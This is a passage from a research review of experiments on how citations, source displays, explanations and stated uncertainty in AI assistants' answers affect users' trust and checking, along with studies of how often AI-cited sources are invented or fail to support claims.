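Ding and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that even random citations raised trust. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and a random citation lowered it by 0.27 compared with a relevant one. Together, these estimates suggest that a random citation raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citation, but the paper reports no direct test of that difference. With groups of this size, its standard error would be roughly 0.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although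 each person gave around ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Few participants looked at the addresses, which is better evidence for the signal. They moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. In the rest, a relevant citation and a random one looked the same. Most of the rise in trust must therefore have come from the numbers in brackets or from something else that went with them, possibly the short extra delay while the website searched for sources.

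The lower trust in random citations is hard to explain because people checked only a tenth of the answers. If the whole drop of 0.27 came from those answers, checking would have had to lower trust in them by almost three points. But random citations that people checked still had an average trust rating of 7.55. Some of the drop may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

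### Trust as not checking

To explain their results, Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a kind of "anti-monitoring". People who trust a mechanic, for example, leave the car at the garage without watching the repair. On this theory, readers trust an answer more when a citation gives them the chance to check it, and because they trust it, they don't check. The researchers also point to social proof, the tendency to treat other people's endorsement as a guide, because a cited page looks like its writer's endorsement of the answer.

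Ding and colleagues found lower trust in answers that people checked, as the theory predicts. The correlation doesn't show whether people checked because they already doubted the answer or trusted it less because the citations disappointed them.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among 20 people who used Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they needed to check them.

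However, people also skip checking because it is too much trouble, as the doubtful junior designers in Yoon and colleagues' workshops did, so skipping it does not always show trust.

### Links, coloured highlights and invented approval ratings

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone read the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, but different groups saw different additions to it.

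Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings.

| Addition to the AI answer | What participants saw | Change in trust compared with the plain AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| References | Links they could click | +0.091 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Colours marking well-supported and doubtful statements | −0.157 |
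| Explanation | A general account of how AI search works, with pros and cons | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Social feedback | The percentage of users who found the information helpful | +0.018 (not significant) |

Links did raise trust, but only by about 1.5% of the length of the scale. The gain was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, those on jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. Links also made people slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend.

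Li and Aral then tested whether the links had to work and be relevant to raise trust. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one link replaced by a dead link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Each participant in the references group saw a mix of intact and altered answers. Trust was 0.021 points lower for the altered answers, which was not a significant difference. The true drop could be as large as 0.05, about half the gain from having links.

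Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. This goes further than their experiment, which changed only one link per answer, so participants may have seen a bad link among several good ones. The experiment shows that people didn't penalise an answer for one bad link, but not that they would trust an answer more if all its links were invented.

Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page than those who saw the answer without them, so they did not ignore the links. Li and Aral found no sign that the extra time helped participants notice the bad links.

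The highlighting lowered trust, although it gave readers more information without a click. Statements were marked green if Google had found similar content, and orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.338 points lower when an answer had only orange highlights than when it had both colours. Nobody saw an answer with only green highlights, so the experiment can't show whether a mark of high confidence would raise trust.

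Lower trust may have been the right response, because Li and Aral put the orange highlights on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

The explanation in this experiment described AI search in general and gave no reasons for the particular answer. Its lack of effect is therefore weak evidence about whether a design assistant's explanation for moving a button would affect trust.

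The percentages in the social feedback were random numbers unrelated to the answer, but readers had no way to tell. Half the versions showed a figure between 65% and 95%, and half showed one between 5% and 35%. The low figures reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with the high ones, more than twice the effect of adding links.

### Votes for answers with more citations

People also favour answers with citations when they ask their own questions. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where anyone could ask two unnamed AI models with web search the same question, compare their answers side by side and vote for the better one. They collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

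They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches, and added a term for citations:

**Log-odds that answer A beats answer B = strength of model A − strength of model B + *β* × (difference in citations)**

Miroyan and colleagues estimated a citation coefficient, *β*, of 0.209, where a value above zero means that people prefer the answer with more citations. If two equally strong models gave answers that differed by one unit on the paper's citation scale, the answer with more citations would win about 55% of the votes.

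To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to. Responses with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (*β* = 0.29), but so did responses with more irrelevant ones (*β* = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

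The researchers emphasise that these results are correlations, because they did not add or remove citations to test the effect. The strength terms in the formula account for the possibility that better models cite more. When the researchers compared types of source, they also held the number of citations constant. People voted slightly more often for answers that cited technology sites and slightly less often for those that cited Wikipedia.

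Other differences between answers may still explain the preference. Longer answers won more votes (*β* = 0.334) and have room for more citations, and it is unclear whether the citation estimate controls for length. Answers that make more claims will also tend to have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones. People may have voted for the fuller answers without considering their sources.

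Cited answers may win votes partly because they sound more certain. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that connecting a model to web search reduced its use of hedging words such as "may" and "perhaps" by up to 60%. This problem does not affect the two experiments, because the researchers added citations without rewriting the answers.

The preference for citations was strongest when people asked for analysis. It was not significant when they wanted practical instructions, such as how to fix a software problem. People can test instructions by trying them, so they may have less need for a citation. A designer can rarely test advice about her checkout page that quickly.

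None of this work recorded whether people acted on the answers. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, did so in a pilot where only six people decided whether to adopt a chatbot's answers to quiz questions. Half the answers were wrong. When the chatbot expressed no doubt, participants adopted 63% of answers with a matching citation and 60% of those with an unrelated one. This hints that people rely on matching and unrelated citations about equally, but the pilot can't show whether citations raise reliance because every answer had one.

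### When the reader already has an opinion

Citations may raise trust less when people have strong views. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 liberal and conservative Americans read six chatbot answers on subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, and to include either three citations or none.

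Citations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the answer agreed with the reader. The chatbot's position mattered much more. People rated its competence about 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale when it agreed with them than when it challenged them. Moderate answers scored as high as agreeing ones.

The experiment was small, and each person saw each combination of viewpoint and citations only once, so it would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral measured. The participants also saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources. Even so, Li and Aral's much larger sample showed no significant gain from links when the subject was gun control, immigration, healthcare or tax, which are also subjects many Americans have firm opinions about.

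If the same holds for design, a link to a guideline might do little to persuade a designer who is already convinced that the checkout button belongs below the summary, while a colleague with no opinion would be easier to persuade. Researchers have not tested this.

People may also care less about sources when they think a question is a matter of taste. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked crowd workers to explain which of two AI answers they trusted more. Sources often decided their choice on factual subjects, but one worker wrote that "sources are not needed for subjective questions". A designer might feel the same about advice on whether a page looks friendly, even though user research could answer that.

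### Where the sources appear

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) tested whether where a chatbot displays its sources makes a difference. They asked 394 people in the US to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. All the chatbot's answers drew on web sources, but one group could not see them. The other four groups each saw them in one of four formats, which were a list that opened on request, cards that appeared on hover, a list below each answer, and a sidebar.

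None of the four ways of displaying sources significantly changed how credible people found the chatbot, compared with hiding the sources. This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, but a small effect could have gone undetected because each group had only about 80 people, and they rated the chatbot once, after the whole conversation.

In the sidebar, credibility rose with the number of citations. By He and Liu's estimates, a sidebar would make the chatbot seem less credible than no sources at all until a conversation had around 20 citations, and more credible after that. The 20-citation estimate is rough because the sidebar's disadvantage at low citation counts was not statistically significant. A sidebar with only a few entries may draw attention to how little evidence there is.

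He and Liu also report that the sidebar made people agree more with the claims they were researching. This is weak evidence that sidebars persuade people, because the study's statistical model lets the effect of each display vary with the number of citations. The figure they highlight therefore appears to describe a conversation with no citations, in which the sidebar would be empty.

### When it is reasonable to trust a citation unread

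It is often sensible to trust a citation without opening it, though these experiments can make readers who do so look gullible. Few people look up the references in a textbook. Most assume that an author who names sources has probably read them, and that someone would have complained if the sources didn't support the text.

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment may have arrived with a habit of trusting answers that cite sources. Those who never moved the mouse over a citation couldn't tell a random one from a relevant one, so trusting both equally was not a mistake given what they could see. The researchers had deliberately broken the usual connection between citing a source and having a relevant one. Their results show that people respond to citations, but not that doing so is unreasonable when that connection holds.

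Whether it is reasonable depends on how often a system cites sources when it is right and when it is wrong:

**Odds that a cited answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers with a citation / share of wrong answers with a citation)**

Suppose a design assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. It finds a source for 80% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones. A second assistant is just as accurate but attaches a source to every recommendation.

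| | Cites selectively | Cites everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with a citation | 68 | 100 |
| Of these, right | 56 (82%) | 70 (70%) |
| Recommendations without a citation | 32 | 0 |
| Of these, right | 14 (44%) | – |

With the first assistant, a designer who notices the citation has good reason to raise her confidence from 70% to 82%, even if she doesn't open it. She also has reason to be wary of advice without a citation. With the second assistant, a citation should not change her confidence.

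Łajewska and Balog's experiment resembles the first case. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in 165 when they then saw the same pairs with accurate information about each answer's quality.

In two-thirds of the comparisons, this information was about sources. The better answer came with the passages that supported it, and the worse one came with a notice that it had no traceable source. Workers switched from the worse answer to the better one in 50 of these 200 comparisons. The notice may have influenced them more than the passages did, and a commercial tool is unlikely to label its own answers so bluntly. But the result shows that people can benefit from a signal when it accompanies the better answer.

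The defence fails when a system cites sources for wrong answers as often as for right ones. Ding and colleagues' website did this even for people who saw relevant citations, because it attached the top search results to each answer after the chatbot had written it, without checking whether the answer was true. Any design tool that writes its advice first and then searches for a page on the topic could do the same.

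A citation is a weaker guarantee from an AI system than from a human author. An author who invents a source risks her reputation, while a language model can produce a reference with almost no effort or consequence. The company behind the model has a reason to keep its references accurate only if enough users open them and complain about the bad ones. A popular chatbot may have enough such users. But if an assistant links its advice to a team's own March test, the designer reading it may be the only person who would notice that the recordings show something else.

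She also needs to know which kind of assistant she has. Both kinds would show her a recommendation with a link that looks the same, so she would have to open some of the links to find out how often they are good.

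## When people open the source, and what checking does to trust

Opening a link takes time, so a designer has to decide which recommendations to check.

### When a check is worth the time

A simple rule compares what a check is likely to save with what it costs:

**Check if (chance the advice is wrong) × (cost of acting on wrong advice) × (chance the check reveals the error) > cost of the check**

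Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that moving the checkout button is a mistake. If it is, the team will waste eight hours building the new layout and undoing it. Opening the cited guideline would take her five minutes, and she thinks it would give her a 70% chance of catching the mistake if there is one. Checking would save an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 8 hours, or about 34 minutes. That is more than the five minutes it takes, so she should open the guideline.

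Now suppose that seeing the citation persuades her that the chance of a mistake is only 1%. The value of the check falls to about three minutes, so she skips it. With the other numbers unchanged, she will skip it whenever she puts the chance of a mistake below about 1.5%. The citation makes the check possible, but it can also discourage her from doing it. She is right to skip it if the assistant really is wrong only 1% of the time, but if it is still wrong 10% of the time, each skipped check loses the team about 29 minutes on average.

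The quality of the check matters as much as the designer's doubt. If the guideline is so general that it would reveal a mistake on this page only 10% of the time, opening it is worth less than five minutes, even when the risk of a mistake is the original 10%. An hour of test recordings might reveal far more, but no check is worth an hour when the risk is 10%.

The rule is a simplification, because a check can also mislead her into rejecting good advice, and she can only guess at the probabilities. She also spends the five minutes herself, but a developer may be the one who spends the eight hours.

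Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance similarly, and the results of their maze experiments fit the rule. Biswas and Lin relate checking to information foraging, a 1990s theory that people weigh the value of evidence against the time and effort of finding it.

### How often people check

In the real chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users sent 368,644 replies to answers containing a claim or recommendation they could check. In 28.7% of these replies, the user visibly questioned the answer, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it.

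Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned the answer more than 70% of the time. These sceptical conversations were more common when the user first asked for technical help (14.0%) than for help with writing (5.2%).

The 28.7% figure could be too low as a measure of checking, because the records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who read the source and was satisfied would count as having carried on. The figure could also be too high, because it counts users who ask "Are you sure?", and asking the system that made the claim is a weak check.

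Surveys produce much higher figures for checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. About 95% said they sometimes verified answers, 4% said they never did and 1% said they always did. The most common ways of checking were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. When asked what motivated them to double-check, 39% chose important or high-stakes subjects, as the rule would predict.

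People may overstate how much they check, or count a glance as a check. For *I'm Not Sure, But*, a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues recorded clicks and asked participants what they had based their answers on. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

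Two other experiments also recorded whether people opened sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave people links to outside websites, while *Show me the evidence* put the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer.

| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (Biswas and Lin) | Asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer | 28.7% of replies |
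| People's own questions to a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Medical questions (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | Clicking a link | 31% to 35% of answers |
| Factual questions online (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Clicking a link | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Factual questions on a video call with a researcher (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Checking a source | 63.8% of tasks with sources |
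| Fact-checking with the evidence on the page (*Show me the evidence*) | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of participants |

These rates measure different things, but they suggest that checking depends heavily on the circumstances. People checked far more when a researcher was watching or when the evidence was one click away on the same page. The online experiments in the last four rows also paid a set fee, so a wrong answer didn't reduce participants' pay and, by the rule, they had little reason to check. Designers have more at stake, but they also have deadlines to meet.

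### Sources and explanations have different effects on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues began their 2025 research by watching 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in nine of 13 when it was wrong. On average, they were slightly more confident in those wrong answers (6.15 out of 7) than in the right ones (5.97).

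ChatGPT often gave no sources unless participants asked, and at first they rarely did. In a second round, the researchers suggested prompts such as a request for supporting sources. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking the sources. However, in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

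The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave advice that was right for four questions and wrong for the other four. The advice came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. All the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

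| How often people agreed with the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by six percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten. The increase was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, but people with sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

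Adding an explanation cancelled most of the sources' benefit. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers when they had both, almost as many as when they had neither. They were slightly less likely to click a link with an explanation present, although that difference was not significant. An explanation may make people feel that they already know enough. Many AI assistants give both by default, so the results for sources alone may be a poor guide to how people use them.

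The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. Theta was right half the time, and people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, the two displays would perform equally well at an AI accuracy of about 57%, and showing both would be better above that. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. People might learn to trust a better AI more, which would change these figures.

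The researchers chose unusually hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. This explains why people who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more when it was wrong than when it was right. A designer who knows her product well might catch more of an assistant's mistakes on her own.

### What happened when people clicked

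Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. People spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with 1.1 minutes when they had links but didn't open any.

| Share of answers that were correct | No sources available | Sources available, not opened | Sources opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
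| When the AI was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did better, and the gap was wider when the AI was wrong. But they chose to open it, so they may already have been more careful or more interested in the question. The difference between the last two columns therefore doesn't measure how much opening the source itself helped.

If clicking did account for the whole difference, a source would have corrected only about one wrong answer in eight. In the designer's rule, the chance that a check reveals an error would then be about 0.13 instead of 0.7. Her five-minute check would save about six minutes on average, barely enough to justify it. People answering trivia questions for a set fee may read less closely than a designer who has to defend a layout, but 0.7 could still be too high for a quick look at a link.

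In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer," one wrote. Another 29 said they had rejected answers for having no sources, although answers without sources were just as likely to be right in this experiment.

Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. Participants rated that confidence at 4.92 out of 7 when Theta gave only its answer and 5.43 when it also gave sources. Most accepted the wrong answer in both cases, so many were more confident in a mistake when they had sources.

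### Contradictions within an answer

A reader can sometimes find an error without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, give a share of roughly half.

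People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more doubtful. Even so, most people accepted an answer that simple arithmetic could disprove. A designer may therefore not notice when an assistant's reasons for moving a button conflict with its own figures.

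### Stated uncertainty as a prompt to check

A tool can encourage checking by hedging its answers. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any other resources. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, regardless of whether the answers were right.

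| | No hedging | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% (by coincidence) |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction.

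Hedging did not make people click the AI's links more often. But in the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, a significant difference. People may prefer to look for evidence beyond the AI's links when its answer is hedged.

The main drawback of hedging was that people became less willing to use the system. One participant found it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it." A company that sells a design assistant may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid hedging. People also tended to take longer with hedged answers. Hedging helped people who were using a poor AI, but they still did no better than people without any AI. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and hedges at random would mostly cast doubt on good advice, so a tool needs to hedge mainly where it is likely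 to be wrong.

Later research found smaller effects on checking and on people's impressions. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, or to dispute the answer, when the AI had expressed uncertainty. Relative to the number of users who carried on, about 10% more asked and about 4% more disputed than after other answers. These are correlations, and an AI may express more uncertainty on questions where people would have queried the answer anyway.

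Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. People rated the accuracy of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62 out of 5 and those marked high-confidence at 3.77. The difference was significant but small, perhaps because participants had no decision to make and nothing to check.

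Stated confidence can also discourage checking if people misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who differed on whether a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." A designer who interprets "87% confident" this way would assume a mistake is very unlikely and skip the check, although the figure implies a 13% chance of error.

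### Evidence inside the answer

Another way to encourage checking is to make it easier. In the fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page, then had to choose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They had five minutes for each claim.

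Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People relied on the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change these rates, unlike in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. This may be because the explanations quoted the evidence and people could easily compare the two. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

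The experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance, because every participant had them. "Do more research" was also an easy choice, because participants didn't have to do the research or then decide where to put the button, as designers do when they reject an assistant's recommendation in real work.

Explanations again seemed to replace some of the reading. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% with the two kinds of explanation. Similarly, a designer might read a summary of five test sessions instead of reviewing the sessions.

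Showing evidence on the page has other drawbacks. It takes up space and attention, and some users of PaperTrail complained of clutter. Someone also has to choose the extracts, and a misleading selection can be more persuasive than none. Participants in the fact-checking study couldn't see the names of the sources, which had been removed to avoid bias, so they looked for other signs of quality, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics. Designers could likewise trust an assistant more because it quotes "five of eight participants", even if it had counted wrongly.

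Warren and colleagues interviewed chatbot users, who liked the idea of short extracts from a source because the extracts would take less effort to check. The designer could watch a 20-second clip of a shopper failing to find the button far more quickly than an hour-long recording. She would still need the full recording to find out whether the clip was typical.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

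A tool can also ask the designer for her own answer before it shows a recommendation. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice. Biswas and Lin, summarising earlier experiments, write that such steps may reduce overreliance but take effort.

Deciding first can show a designer where a check is most worthwhile. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two layouts and is right 90% of the time, the designer alone is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A wrong layout still wastes eight hours, but the check is now watching some recordings, which takes 25 minutes and reveals a mistake 70% of the time.

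| Out of 100 recommendations | She had chosen the same layout | She had chosen the other layout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 66 | 34 |
| Cases in which the assistant is wrong | 3 (5%) | 7 (21%) |
| Value of a check | 15 minutes | 69 minutes |

She saves the team about 14 hours, after subtracting her checking time, if she checks all 100 recommendations, and about 25 hours if she checks only the 34 she disagrees with. Deciding first is therefore worthwhile in this example if it takes her less than about six minutes per recommendation.

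The advantage shrinks if she and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then less reassuring. She may also become attached to her first choice. In the share-price experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, confident people seldom switched to the AI's answer. A step that protects her from wrong advice could also lead her to reject good advice without checking it.

### Doubt that leads to checking, and checking that changes trust

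In *Show me the evidence*, people who said they used the evidence more often tended to trust the AI less. The correlation was −0.29, so differences in trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in the use of evidence. Participants rated their trust only after assessing all eight claims, so the correlation could mean that doubtful people checked more, that people lost trust because of what they read, or both.

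The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues offers evidence that doubt can lead to checking. The researchers hedged answers at random, so the hedging must have caused the differences between hedged and unhedged answers. In the first-person group, hedging lowered people's confidence in the AI's answer from 3.88 to 3.44 out of 5 and led them to search the internet more. The wording made them doubt the answer before they had looked anything up.

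The best evidence for the opposite direction comes from the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues. After participants had rated their trust in the chatbot, the researchers told them whether its answer was correct and asked them to rate their trust again. This resembles a check that takes no effort and always gives the right result. Among people who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Confidence labels and source icons no longer affected trust once people knew whether the answer was correct.

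Checking can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on what it reveals. One wrong answer lowered trust in the chatbot about three times as much as one right answer raised it. If every check had these effects, average trust would rise when more than about 76% of answers were right and fall when fewer were. This threshold is rough, because each participant saw only one answer, and people who have already checked 20 recommendations would probably react less to the next one. Real sources also seldom settle a question as clearly as a researcher's announcement does.

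In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had opened a source rated the AI's justification lower than those who had not. The gap was 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when the AI was right and 0.79 when it was wrong. People who already doubted the AI's answer may have been more likely to open a source, which would explain a gap in both cases. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that some people also lowered their rating because of what they read. However, the wrong answers that led people to open a source may have already looked worse than the others.

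Designers who open sources may trust AI recommendations less because they already had doubts, so a company that finds lower trust among them can't conclude that its links are damaging trust. To test whether opening sources changes trust, the company could ask a random half of its designers to open the source for certain recommendations, and record everyone's trust before and after. It would also need to know which recommendations were sound, because a rise in trust after good advice and a fall after bad advice could average out to no change.

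## Whether the citation supports the recommendation

When a designer opens the guideline that an AI assistant cites for moving her checkout button, she could find any of four problems.

| Problem | In the checkout example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The link is dead, and nobody ever published such a guideline | Look for the source in bibliographic databases or web archives |
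| The source does not support the statement | The guideline covers sign-up forms and has nothing on checkout speed | Compare each statement with the cited page |
| The AI did not use the source | The AI wrote its advice first and found a matching guideline afterwards | Alter the passages the AI reads and see whether its citation changes |
| The source does not justify the advice | The guideline is right about most shops but not this one | Ask experts to judge the advice, or test it with users |

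A single score for citation quality can hide what is wrong with a citation. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine AI assistants 30 questions and scored the 1,517 references in their answers. They separately rated how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective each reference was, from one to four points. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20, while those of Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese assistant, averaged 11.65.

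References that didn't exist got the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance, so a low total could mean that an assistant invented sources or that it cited real but unhelpful ones. The scores therefore can't be read as error rates. Qwen, another Chinese assistant, had the second-highest score for authority (3.22 out of 4) but the lowest for relevance (2.03). A designer who judged its references by their publishers would have thought well of sources that often had little to do with her question.

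Ouyang and Narechania collected these answers in July 2025. Researchers have since measured some of the four problems separately, mostly with newer models.

### Sources that do not exist

Models invent many sources when they write references from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They searched four bibliographic databases for every title. The share of responses with an invented paper ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%.

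Assistants that search the web usually do better. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and research tools. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. They classed 3% to 13% of links as invented, but some of those pages may have been real because the archive is incomplete.

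More recent work found lower rates. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same categories to real conversations with four assistants and to replays with newer models, and found that 1% to 2% of cited links were invented. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had five tools, running on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, search for articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Every article the tools named was real, though two of their reports gave real articles the wrong titles.

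*GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14% and 95% of citations from 13 models were invalid, and that web search made no consistent difference.

Software can catch most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, and the share of links that failed to open fell from 5–16% to under 1%. But the tool can't check whether a linked page supports the statement.

### Sources that do not support the statement

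Researchers usually measure support by splitting an answer into statements, downloading the cited pages and using a language model to judge whether the pages support each statement. They then compare some of these judgments with their own.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked whether citations supported the claims in research reports by 14 models. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, did the same for the summaries Google shows above its search results, using trending searches. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked these Google summaries on health questions.

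| Study | What the AI produced | Statements the cited source supported |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Xu and colleagues | Google summaries, March and April 2026 | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries on health, September 2026 | 57% |
| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | Answers from ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants | 30% to 46%, counting only the citation right after the claim |

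The two Google studies report failure rates of 11% and 43% for the same product. Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed questions from a medical benchmark, and these may be harder to answer from a few web pages than a trending search. The teams also used different software to judge whether the citations supported the summaries. The gap is too wide for either figure to serve as a general error rate for Google's summaries.

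In the research reports, at least 94% of the 11 models' links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. A designer who opened a link and skimmed the page would usually find what she expected, and might stop before noticing that the page didn't contain the claimed fact. The support figures may be somewhat too low because Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover.

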